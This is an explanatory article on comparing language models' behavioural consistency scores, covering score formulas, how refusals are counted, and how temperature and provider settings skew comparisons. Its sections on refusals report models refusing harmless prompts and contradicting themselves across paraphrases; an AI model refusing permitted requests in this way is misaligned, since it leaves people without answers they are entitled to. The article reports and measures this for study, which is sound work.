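# Comparing behavioural consistency scores across different language models

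## What does a consistency score measure, and what does comparing two models with it assume?

A behavioural consistency score summarises how often a language model behaves the same way when it should. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They usually draw each token at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This variation is harmless, even welcome, when someone wants ideas for a birthday party, but it matters more when the answer is a diagnosis or a decision to delete a file.

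Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. The model has to approve each request, deny it or pass it to a member of staff. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks for a refund on a kettle 35 days after buying it. The shop sends the same prompt containing this request to two models, five times each. Model A denies the request four times and passes it to staff once. Model B approves it twice, denies it twice and passes it to staff once. Most people would call Model A more consistent.

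Neither result shows which model handles refunds correctly. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, define consistency separately from correctness, so a model can be consistently wrong, or right on average while its answers vary between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that fails on the same tasks every time from one that fails equally often but at random.

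### Kinds of consistency

Researchers use the word "consistency" for several different things. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition or standard measure, and some of the definitions contradict each other. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, report the same problem with the related term "robustness" and add that the lack of standard definitions makes results hard to compare across studies.

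The refund example tests repeat consistency, which is whether a model behaves the same way when the identical prompt is run several times. Paraphrase consistency is whether it behaves the same way across prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning, such as "Can I return this?" and "Is it possible to send this back?" Studies of rewording do not always measure paraphrase consistency. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell, while the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. If paraphrasing makes a model miss one question it had answered correctly and correctly answer another it had missed, its accuracy stays the same even though both answers changed, so stable accuracy is weak evidence of stable behaviour.

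Another kind concerns pairwise choices that should form an order. If a model judges act X worse than Y, and Y worse than Z, it should also judge X worse than Z. This property is called transitivity. If the model instead judges Z worse than X, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the three acts fits them. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models on 12 sets of paired moral violations, reading the probability of each choice from the first token of the answer. Their weakest test required only that some fixed order match at least half of the choices on every pair. No model passed in all 12 sets, and GPT-5.2 did best, passing in 10. When the researchers swapped which moral violation came first in each pair, the ranking or the pattern of transitivity violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons.

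A model's inconsistent choices may be just noise around a real underlying order. *Utility Engineering* (2025) provides evidence for some real order, at least in larger models, whose preferences were more decisive, held up better across variations of the same comparison, and fitted a single scale of value more closely. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a stricter test. If a model prefers X to Y at least half the time, and Y to Z at least half the time, it should prefer X to Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Every combination of model and dataset failed this test, by more than random noise around any single ranking could explain. Both findings can be true, because a single scale may fit larger models better and still leave systematic exceptions. Whether a model is scored as having an order therefore depends partly on how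 strict the test is.

Two further kinds involve what happened earlier in a conversation, and they are easy to confuse. Consistency under pressure is whether a model keeps its answer over several turns while the user objects or insists that it is wrong. Agreement with its own earlier output involves no objection at all. The researcher puts the model's previous answer back into the prompt and checks whether the decision changes. Lee and Park, who explicitly separate their measure from flips under challenge, did this with student decision scenarios in Korean. The share of changed decisions ran from 0.01 to 0.85 across models. (Their paper is a preprint, and one of the two has patents pending on the prompting method that it tests.)

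The broadest kind is consistency across related tasks, where behaviour in one task matches behaviour in another that ought to draw on the same disposition. A model lacks this consistency if, for example, it rates honesty as its highest value in a questionnaire but recommends a lie in a scenario where lying is convenient. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' self-reported values did not predict their later judgments. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) studies the same kind of mismatch.

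A model can score well on one kind of consistency without scoring well on another. Some of the models that Lee and Park tested gave very similar responses to a repeated prompt but often reversed their decisions when given their earlier output as context.

### Four basic scores

All these kinds need a way to turn several answers into one number. For an item run n times, such as the refund prompt, n_k is the number of runs that gave answer k. Most scores in use are versions of four simple ones.

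Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. Five runs make ten pairs. Model A's four denials make six matching pairs, so its pairwise agreement is 0.6. The formula gives the same result. The denials contribute 4 × 3 and the single referral contributes 1 × 0, and dividing the total by 5 × 4 gives 12/20, or 0.6. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) use this score in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* and note that it is identical to the item-level term in Fleiss' agreement framework, an older statistical method for measuring how much several raters agree.

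Modal share is the share of runs that give the most common answer. The unanimity rate is the share of items on which every run gives the same answer, so each item counts as either 1 or 0. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, in bits. It is 0 when all runs agree and highest when every available answer is equally common.

| Score | Formula for one item | Model A (4-1) | Model B (2-2-1) |
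|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / [n(n − 1)] | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Modal share | largest n_k / n | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Unanimity | 1 if one answer takes all n runs, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy | −Σ (n_k/n) log₂(n_k/n) | 0.72 bits | 1.52 bits |

For a whole test, researchers average the item values. Unlike the other three, entropy goes up as consistency goes down, so Lee and Park divide it by its maximum, log₂ of the number of available actions, and subtract the result from 1. With the shop's three actions, model A scores 0.54 and model B 0.04. If the shop had allowed only "deny" and "pass on", the same five answers from model A would have scored 0.28.

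In the table, the two models have the same unanimity score, but A does much better on the other scores. On a larger set of items, two scores can even rank the models in opposite orders.

The number of runs also affects some scores more than others. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and a single alternative otherwise, its expected pairwise agreement is 0.82 for any number of runs. Its expected unanimity rate is 0.59 over five runs but 0.35 over ten, so a unanimity rate means little unless the number of runs is reported with it.

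None of these formulas specifies what counts as the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured unanimity both on the complete text of the response and on only the final answer that a program extracted from it. They ran five models ten times each, with temperature (the setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities over the next token) at zero, which should in theory remove the randomness. On college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs on 50% of questions, but it did not give the same text in all ten runs on any question. Those models are now old and the figures are mainly of historical interest, but anyone who computes such a score today still has to choose between comparing text and comparing answers.

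### Why safety researchers want to compare models

A model that behaves badly in the same way every time needs a different remedy from one that behaves badly now and then. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) associate stable failures with misalignment, meaning the pursuit of a goal that the developers did not intend, and erratic failures with industrial accidents. They split a model's error into bias, which is steady, and variance, which changes between runs, and call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". When they averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to hard science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. Pooling answers therefore helps with an erratic model, but if a model is reliably wrong, developers have to look for the cause in its training, including the training objective.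 Pooling is also of little use once a model acts in the world, because an agent usually cannot take back an email or restore a deleted file and try again. A developer choosing between two models would want to know which of these problems each one has. A high consistency score is not always a good sign, because the consistent behaviour may be harmful.

### Three assumptions behind a comparison

Suppose model A averages 0.8 on some consistency score and model B averages 0.7. To conclude that A behaves more consistently, one has to assume three things about the score:

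- It has the same zero for both models. A model with no stable behaviour at all would get the same value whichever of the two it was.
- It has the same ceiling for both, so that perfectly stable behaviour would earn the same top value.
- It responds equally to a real change in behaviour. If both models became steadier by the same amount, both scores would rise by the same amount.

Psychologists have a related requirement, called measurement invariance, for tests they give to different groups of people. The test items must measure the same thing in each group. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, treats this as necessary for valid comparisons between humans and language models. Its argument doesn't cover comparisons between models, but the same reasoning applies, because two models with different training and tendencies are also two populations. We can't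 assume that one test works the same way on both.

The assumption that both models' scores have the same zero point is the easiest to break. A model that picks at random among k answers has an expected pairwise agreement of 1/k, which is 0.5 for two answers and 0.25 for four. Suppose that, on a question with four options, model A picks at random between two and never uses the others, while model B picks at random among all four. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25, although neither has a settled answer. Avoiding two options is in a sense a form of consistency, but probably not the kind a reader of the score had in mind. Rabanser and colleagues deal with this for agents by fixing the end points of the score. Their outcome consistency for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. It is 0 when success and failure are equally common and 1 when the result is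 always the same. This works neatly because each run has only two possible outcomes.

The ceiling can differ for reasons unrelated to the model's dispositions. Atil and colleagues tested a hosted copy of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, at temperature zero, and it gave the same final answer in all ten runs on only 22% of the college mathematics questions. When they ran the model on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, its results were deterministic. They could only speculate about what the hosting companies' systems were doing, but the difference suggests that comparing a hosted model with a local one may partly mean comparing two computer systems.

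Equal response is the hardest assumption to check, and the arithmetic of the scores already puts it in doubt, because the same slip lowers a steady model's score more than a shaky one's. Over five runs, one stray answer lowers a perfectly steady model's pairwise agreement from 1 to 0.6, while a second stray answer that matches the first lowers it only to 0.4. A unanimity score falls from 1 to 0 at the first stray answer and stays there at the second.

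A score can also reflect differences that are not changes in behaviour. Newcomb and Ochoa asked six models to translate written software requirements into logical formulas, with five runs for each of 15 requirements. GPT 5.2 had the lowest pairwise agreement, at 0.37, against 0.67 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but the best accuracy on a single attempt, at 0.83. Although the same rule was used to score all six models, GPT 5.2's agreement was low partly because it sometimes wrote equivalent formulas in different ways, which the rule counted as disagreement.

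A score can also make the opposite error and reward a habit. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reviews studies that gave human personality questionnaires to language models. In a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Yet the standard statistic for internal consistency could look acceptable even when the answers lacked the structure the questionnaire assumes. The same review cites refusal rates near 30% across major models on standard human scales. If the researcher counts a refusal as an answer, a model that declines an item every time is perfectly consistent on it by any of the four formulas.

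## How should refusals and missing answers be counted?

A refusal is a response that declines to give the answer or perform the act that the user asked for. Some models refuse far more often than others, so anyone who compares their consistency has to decide what a refusal does to the score. Researchers use four rules:

- Count a refusal as one more answer, so that two refusals agree with each other.
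- Drop refusals and compute the score from the answers that remain.
- Count a refusal as a failure, so that it never agrees with anything, not even another refusal.
- Compare the models only on prompts that both of them answered.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs 100 prompts twice on each of two models and measures the share of prompts on which a model does the same thing both times. Model A refuses 60 of the prompts in both runs. It answers the other 40 in both runs and gives the same answer twice on 24 of them. Model B never refuses, and it gives the same answer twice on 75 prompts, including 20 of the 40 that A answered.

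| Rule | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as answers | (60 + 24)/100 = 0.84 | 75/100 = 0.75 | A |
| Refusals dropped | 24/40 = 0.60 | 75/100 = 0.75 | B |
| Refusals count as failures | 24/100 = 0.24 | 75/100 = 0.75 | B |
| Shared prompts only | 24/40 = 0.60 | 20/40 = 0.50 | A |

Counting refusals as answers gives a high consistency score to a model that steadily refuses. Counting them as failures would give a model that declined all 100 prompts a score of 0, even though its behaviour is completely predictable. Under this second method, model A scores 0.24 because it answers 40% of the prompts and repeats its answer on 60% of those (0.4 × 0.6).

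Dropping refusals can raise a model's score if the model refuses prompts it would have answered inconsistently. Scoring only the prompts that both models answered gives them the same questions, but it discards more than half of the test, and A's refusals still determine which questions are left.

Which rule to use depends on what the score is for. If the shop with the refund requests only wants to predict what its model will do, a model that always refuses to answer is as good as one that always denies the refund. But if the shop wants the model to settle the requests, a refusal is worse because it leaves the request undecided.

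### How refusals select the prompts

B leads A by 0.15 when the researcher drops refusals, but trails by 0.10 on the prompts both models answered. B repeated its answer on 55 of the 60 prompts that A refused (92%), but on only 50% of the 40 that A answered. Dropping refusals therefore compares A's score on the 40 prompts where B is less consistent with B's score on all 100. This is a selection effect, meaning that the way the sample arose is related to what is being measured.

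Excluding refusals can also make A look more consistent than it is. If A refused mainly when it was unsure, the remaining prompts would be the ones on which it is steady.

Comparing the models on shared prompts doesn't settle which is more consistent overall, because nobody knows what A would have done on the 60 prompts it refused. It might have repeated itself on none or all of them, so its score on the full test could be anywhere from 0.24, which is its score when refusals count as failures, to 0.84, its score when they count as answers. A would have to repeat itself on at least 52 of the 60 to overtake B.

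*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) found a similar reversal in real models, though it measures persuasion, not consistency. It ranks 15 models with several different tests, and its main rule scores a refused or empty attempt as zero. When the researchers also scored one test using only the paragraphs that supported the false claim in question, the models that declined most looked the most persuasive, with GPT-5.6-Sol at 91% against a median of 63%. The test's average agreement with the other reliable tests rose from -0.26 to 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model's high score on the attempts it is willing to make may reflect its skill or which attempts those were.

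The shared-prompts rule also becomes harder to use as the number of models grows. In MakeMePay, one of the persuasion games, no episode had a score from all 15 models once the researchers excluded refusals.

Excluding refusals can also affect comparisons between versions of one model. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) removed refusals from most of its tasks before scoring. On a set of 14,000 medical questions, the original Llama-70B refused 633 times, a version trained to sound warm refused 50 times, and a cold version refused 710 times. No version refused more than about 5% of the questions, so the effect on the scores is probably small. On a disinformation task, the study kept refusals and marked them as correct. It identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which would also match a medical answer that begins "I cannot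 rule out appendicitis".

### What consistency studies have done

Cho, Cho and Seo (2025), in *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives*, counted refusals as answers. They tested chatbots on 13 claims about North Korea, seven of them false rumours, and gave each model each claim five times, in up to three languages. They labelled every response as true, false, uncertain or refused, and defined consistency as 1 divided by the number of different labels. Four "uncertain" responses and one refusal therefore score 1/2. They chose this strict formula because even one refusal can change how a user sees a model.

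In English, Gemini scored 0.92, ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet at 0.81 and ChatGPT-3.5 at 0.73, but it refused 40% of the time. Cho and colleagues attribute Gemini's high score largely to its refusals. The tests date from March 2024, so the ranking is not evidence of how current models compare.

In their English results for the seven rumours, Gemini scored a perfect 1.00 and refused in 57% of runs. A perfect score means that each rumour got the same label in every run, so Gemini must have refused four rumours every time and given each of the other three one consistent label. Without the refusals, the score would still be 1.00, but it would be based on only three rumours. In Korean, Gemini refused exactly as often but scored only 0.50. Frequent refusals raise this kind of score only when a model refuses the same prompts each time.

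A refusal can also count as closer to some answers than to others. *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) places opinions on a line from -1 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), with neutral at 0. It puts a refusal off the line, 0.5 from neutral and equally far from agreement and disagreement. Switching from a refusal to neutral then counts as a change of 0.5, switching from a refusal to a strong opinion counts as about 1.12, and switching from one strong opinion to the opposite one counts as 2. This avoids treating a refusal as a neutral opinion, though placing it at a different distance would give different scores.

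Dropping refusals has little effect on a score when there are few of them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values with two options per question, got no usable choice in 1.8% of its English responses. Most models still had all 225 short scenarios, while three had 214 and one had 220. The missing scenarios were too few to change an average much, even if they were unusual.

Some studies do not make clear how they count skipped questions. Saxena, Chopra and Tripathi (2024), in *Evaluating Consistency and Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, asked six models each true-or-false question three times and told them to say "skip" if they did not know the answer. The consistent and inconsistent shares add up to 100% for every model, including those that skipped, and the paper does not explain which share includes the skipped questions. Mistral-7b had a consistent share of 63.3%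 and skipped 5.7%, while Llama-2-7b had a consistent share of 60.7% and skipped 3.2%. If the consistent shares include all the skips, counting them as failures would shrink the gap from 2.6 points to less than 0.2.

*JudgeSense* (2026) tests whether language models acting as judges of other models' work give the same verdict when researchers reword the instructions. Where there are refusals, it repeats the comparison on only the items that every judge answered under both wordings, and also gives a figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement. It separately reports how often rewording changed whether a judge gave a verdict. Readers can then see whether the ranking depends on how refusals are counted.

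### When too little is left to score

A model may also fail to give a usable answer without refusing, for instance because its output does not fit the required format. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) met this problem on a large scale in *STONIC*. They tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings, on 5,144 situations from four question sets. One of their tests measures whether a model's ratings predict its choices. The model first rates possible responses to a situation one at a time, then chooses between pairs of them. The score is the share of choices that go to the response with the higher rating, with ties counting as half, minus 0.5. A score of zero means that the ratings predict the choices no better than chance.

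For 10 of the 35 configurations, the results supported a positive relation, with a median score of 0.23. Another seven produced an estimate but failed at least one condition for reporting it, such as having at least 80% usable answers in every question set. GLM-4.7-Flash, for example, had an estimate of 0.18, but only 53% of its answers were usable. The remaining 18 configurations had too few usable answers for an estimate.

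Chetvergov and colleagues do not give those 18 a score of zero, because a zero on their scale would mean that the model's ratings and choices are unrelated, and nobody has observed that. In another test, a model chooses between its own earlier answer and an alternative. If its choice changes when the two options swap places, the researchers count that instability as a zero and include it in the average, but they record an unreadable choice as missing.

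This rule prevents a false result, but the remaining models are not a fair sample. Of the 18 configurations without usable data, 14 were base models, which have had no training in following instructions. All 10 supported configurations had this training. The finding therefore applies mainly to models that are good at following a format.

### Refusals that come and go

Model A in the worked example always refused the same prompts, but real models are less consistent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated requests to small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random draws. The decision to refuse flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Across temperatures, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time. Larger models may behave differently, but *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026),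 which tests agents on biosecurity tasks, also found that refusals varied between runs.

The four rules differ even more on such prompts. Suppose a model refuses a prompt in three of five runs and gives the same answer in the other two. If refusals count as answers, four of the ten pairs of runs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.4. If refusals count as failures, only the pair of real answers matches, and agreement is 0.1. If the researcher drops the refused runs, agreement is 1, even though the model was inconsistent about whether to answer. Under the shared-prompts rule, the researcher must also decide whether a prompt like this counts as answered.

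### Partial answers and blocked responses

Some answers fall between refusing and complying. A model asked which cleaning products are dangerous to mix might explain the danger but leave out the quantities. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 prompts that look harmful but are not, and sorted the responses into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of the prompts on a two-way count of refusal and compliance, but scored 99.7% when partial compliance also counted as useful. The two-way count had apparently treated many careful, partial answers as refusals.

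The choice of categories can change a consistency score. If a model gives a full answer in one run and a partial answer in the next, it is consistent when partial answers count as compliance and inconsistent when they count as refusals. A third category for partial answers avoids forcing them into either group, but it also creates more ways for runs to disagree, so a score with three categories isn't comparable to one with two.

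Sometimes a filter run by the provider stops the response, rather than the model refusing. *BioSecBench-Refusal* counts these provider blocks separately from the model's own refusals and also reports the total. Providers label blocked or declined responses differently, and *JudgeSense* warns that a program that recognises only one company's label would report a refusal rate of zero for all the others. The program would then record their refusals as inconsistent answers. If a provider instead passes sensitive requests to a second model, the score describes the whole service rather than the named model.

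### Does a model refuse consistently?

Refusing is also a behaviour, and a model can do it consistently or not. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied "semantic confusion", where a model refuses a harmless prompt but accepts another with the same meaning. They took 2,000 prompts from existing collections of harmless requests that resemble risky ones, and generated five paraphrases of each. Each paraphrase had to keep close to the original meaning, use different wording and fall in the middle range of an automatic risk score. The resulting test set had about 10,000 prompts.

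The researchers sent the prompts to nine models at temperature 0 and labelled a response as a refusal if it contained wording such as "sorry" or "can't". For each refused prompt, a program then found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. It scored each pair on three differences:

- how far apart the tokens of the two prompts are in the model's internal representation (weight 0.4)
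- how differently the model predicts the next token (weight 0.1)
- how far the prompts differ in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model (weight 0.5)

The average over the five pairs is the prompt's Confusion Index. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index. A high Depth means that confusion is concentrated in some refusals and not spread evenly. Five of the nine models show the range of results:

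| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Mean Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% |

Models that refused more often did not always contradict themselves more. Qwen 3 8B refused more than twice as often as Qwen 2.5 7B but had a lower Confusion Rate. Refusal rate alone would not have distinguished Qwen 3 8B from Mistral 7B, which refused as often but had a Confusion Rate about a hundred times higher.

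The cut-off partly explains the size of that gap. The mean index ranges only from 0.67 to 0.75 across the nine models, and the cut-off is near the top of this range, so a small shift in the mean pushes many refusals over it. The index is also an indirect measure of contradiction. The program looks for similar prompts among everything the model accepted, not only among paraphrases of the refused prompt, so a model that refused all six versions of a request would still get a Confusion Index for them, even though it treated them all alike. A more direct check would be the share of pairs of paraphrases that get the same decision, though a model that hardly ever refuses would score high on this by default.

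Anonto and colleagues also suggest that refusals are more coherent when the wording looks risky. For Mistral 7B, the Confusion Rate was 28% for risky-looking paraphrases, 59% for one group of safe paraphrases and 27% for another. Based on the group sizes, these rates correspond to 5 of 18, 19 of 32 and 3 of 11 refusals. With so few refusals and one safe group as low as the risky one, there is little evidence that risky-looking wording makes refusals more coherent.

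### The Refusal Index

If refusal rates distort comparisons, it would be useful to have a score that stays the same when a model becomes more cautious. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose one for factual questions, where a model should ideally refuse the questions it would get wrong. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of answering it wrongly. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

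Estimating the index takes two passes. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, and in the second it gets the refused questions again with an instruction to always answer. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and would get 40 of the 100 wrong if it had to answer them all. If it gets 12 of the 30 refused questions wrong in the second pass, its error rate on them is 40%, the same as on the whole test, and the index is 0. If it gets 28 wrong, it mostly refused questions it would have answered incorrectly, and the index is high.

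To turn such counts into a correlation, the researchers assume that each question has two hidden, normally distributed values, one for the model's tendency to refuse it and one for its difficulty. The model refuses when the first value passes a threshold, and it answers wrongly when the second passes another. The researchers fit the correlation ρ between the two values to the counts and compute the index as (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2). A more cautious model has a lower threshold for refusing, but ρ can stay the same, so the index should be stable.

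Pan and colleagues tested four prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusal. For five models, they report how much each score varied between the prompts, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Averaged across the models, this was 0.09 for the Refusal Index, 0.39 for the refusal rate and 0.19 for accuracy on the questions the model attempted. Gemma-3-12B was an exception; its figure for the index was 0.23.

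The index's rankings of models were not especially stable, however. Across eight test settings, the agreement between its rankings was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy. The index scored higher, at 0.49 against 0.39, only after the researchers statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate.

The second pass carries over to consistency more easily than the index does. A researcher could take the 60 prompts that model A refused, run each one twice with refusing ruled out, and replace the range from 0.24 to 0.84 with a single figure. That could work when a model refuses because it doesn't know the answer, but Pan and colleagues warn that their method may not extend to safety refusals or to tasks that are not about facts. A model that refuses for safety reasons may refuse again, and if a special instruction does get it to answer, the answer may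 be a poor guide to what the model does under its normal instructions. Their stability test also used the prompt to change how cautious a single model was, whereas two different models may refuse at different rates because of their training. For safety refusals, the researcher may have to leave A's score as a range.

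## How much of the score comes from sampling settings?

The same model can score high or low on repeat consistency depending on its sampling settings. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, with higher logits for more likely tokens. Sampling settings control how the software running the model uses these numbers to choose a token. When two models run under different settings, some or all of the difference between their scores may come from the settings.

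### How temperature changes agreement

Suppose the shop's refund model chooses between two answers, "deny" and "approve". Each is a single token, and the logit of "deny" is higher by 1. To get probabilities, the software divides each logit by the temperature, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of the result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The general formula, as in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), covers any number of tokens. With only two, the probability of the favoured answer is

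p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the gap between the two logits and T is the temperature.

At temperature 1, the model denies the refund with probability 0.73. Two runs agree if both deny or both approve, which happens 61% of the time (p² + (1 − p)²). Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for "deny" and "approve" from 1 to 2. This raises the probability of "deny" to 0.88, so two runs agree 79% of the time. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same in both cases.

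The effect depends on the size of the gap. This table gives the chance that two runs agree:

| Logit gap | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 (in theory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |

Halving the temperature raises a model's consistency score a lot when the model moderately favours one answer, but barely changes it when the answers are almost equally likely or one is almost certain. The same change in temperature can therefore raise one model's score much more than another's. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so a model that gives "deny" a slightly higher logit than the alternatives looks as consistent as one that gives it a much higher logit.

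Agreement depends only on the gap divided by the temperature. A gap of 2 at temperature 1 gives the same 79% as a gap of 1 at temperature 0.5, so nobody can tell from the answers alone whether a model has a stronger preference or a lower temperature. Running two models at different temperatures can therefore reverse their ranking. If model A has a gap of 1 at temperature 0.5 and model B has a gap of 1.5 at temperature 1, A scores 79% and B scores 70%. At any shared temperature above zero, B would score higher.

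The top_p setting can also affect the score. It limits sampling to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability. In the refund example at temperature 1, "deny" has a probability of 0.73, so a top_p of 0.7 would keep only that token and every run would give the same answer.

### What happens in real models

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated risk forecasts and asked them to describe each one with a phrase, such as "very likely", from a fixed list. They ran each prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0 to 0.9 and measured pairwise agreement. For most models, agreement fell considerably as the temperature rose. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with a mean score of 1.0 and no visible change.

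The formula predicts a flat score like GPT-5.4's for a model with very large logit gaps. A researcher would also see a flat score if the temperature setting had no effect, so the score is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

High agreement at temperature 1 isn't unusual when the choice is simple. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, had models mark 900 conversations with high-school mathematics students, deciding whether each student had met certain criteria. Four models marked the same conversations up to seven times at temperature 1. Each model's agreement with itself was between 0.89 and 0.97 on Fleiss' κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

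Temperature can also change which answer a model gives. When Frohn compared single runs with human markers, GPT-5.4 Nano's agreement with the humans was 0.56 at temperature 0 and 0.75 at temperature 1, on a similar chance-corrected scale. The larger GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70 at both. Nano's jump is surprising because the answer at temperature 0 should be close to the most common answer at temperature 1. One possible explanation is that at temperature 0 the software picks the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most likely verdict. Running every model at temperature 0 may produce behaviour that is consistent but not typical of the model.

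### Why researchers often cannot match the settings

Many recent models do not let users set the temperature, so the obvious remedy, running all the models at the same temperature, is often unavailable. These are mostly reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Migration guide* and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. It also includes Google's advice, as reported by Frohn, and DeepSeek's, as reported by Akimitsu (2026) in *Wrong and More Confident*. OpenRouter is a gateway, a service that forwards requests to the companies that host the models.

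| Model | Can the user change the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | No, any value other than the default returns an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | No, the gateway ignores the setting |
| Gemini 3 models | Yes, but Google advises against it |
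| DeepSeek R1 | No, the setting has no effect and returns no error |

These limits affect which models a study can include. Frohn could vary the temperature of the three GPT-5.4 models only with their reasoning switched off. He left Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview out of the temperature analysis because it had no setting that kept reasoning to a minimum and Google's caution about temperature applied to it as well. The self-agreement results therefore lack the model that agreed best with the human markers in the rest of the study. Frohn also left out every higher reasoning level to save time and money.

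*Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026), which tests models on cause-and-effect estimates, also switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning to set the temperature to 0. This keeps the temperature the same across models but tests a version of GPT-5.4 that many users would not choose. In Frohn's study, moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low reasoning raised its agreement with human markers from 0.70 to 0.76.

A setting that is silently ignored is a greater risk than one that produces an error message. Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a request through OpenRouter with the temperature set to 1.5. OpenAI's own service rejects such requests, but OpenRouter accepted it and returned a normal answer, so a researcher relying on OpenRouter would report a temperature that the model never used.

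Akimitsu had 38 models answer graduate economics problems five times each at a requested temperature of 0. OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek R1 do not obey that setting, so their consistency scores measure the variation under whatever sampling the provider uses. For the other models, the score measures the variation that remains at temperature 0. Akimitsu argues that both measurements are meaningful, because in either case the model has not settled on one answer.

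That is reasonable for describing each model, but it weakens comparisons between them. Akimitsu found that models without a reasoning mode tend to repeat one wrong answer when an irrelevant passage misleads them, while reasoning models vary their answers. The models without a reasoning mode are largely the ones that apply temperature 0, and several of the reasoning models ignore it. Some of the variation may therefore come from sampling rather than reasoning.

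### The One-Word Census

The largest multi-model test of temperature is in *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), a study of how similar models' answers are. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most models answered each prompt eight times at a requested temperature of 1. The main score, measured in bits, is higher when a model's answers are rarer among the other models' answers. One extra bit means the answers are, on average, half as common. A model that always says "oak" scores low on the tree prompt, because 95% of all answers to it were "oak".

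This score measures conformity, and a model can be consistent without conforming. For example, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, although most models chose something else. However, models whose answers varied more between runs also tended to give rarer answers, with a correlation of 0.85.

Parikh therefore repeated the whole test at a requested temperature of 0. For 58 of the 105 models, the answers became less varied. For the other 47, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the variation did not change.

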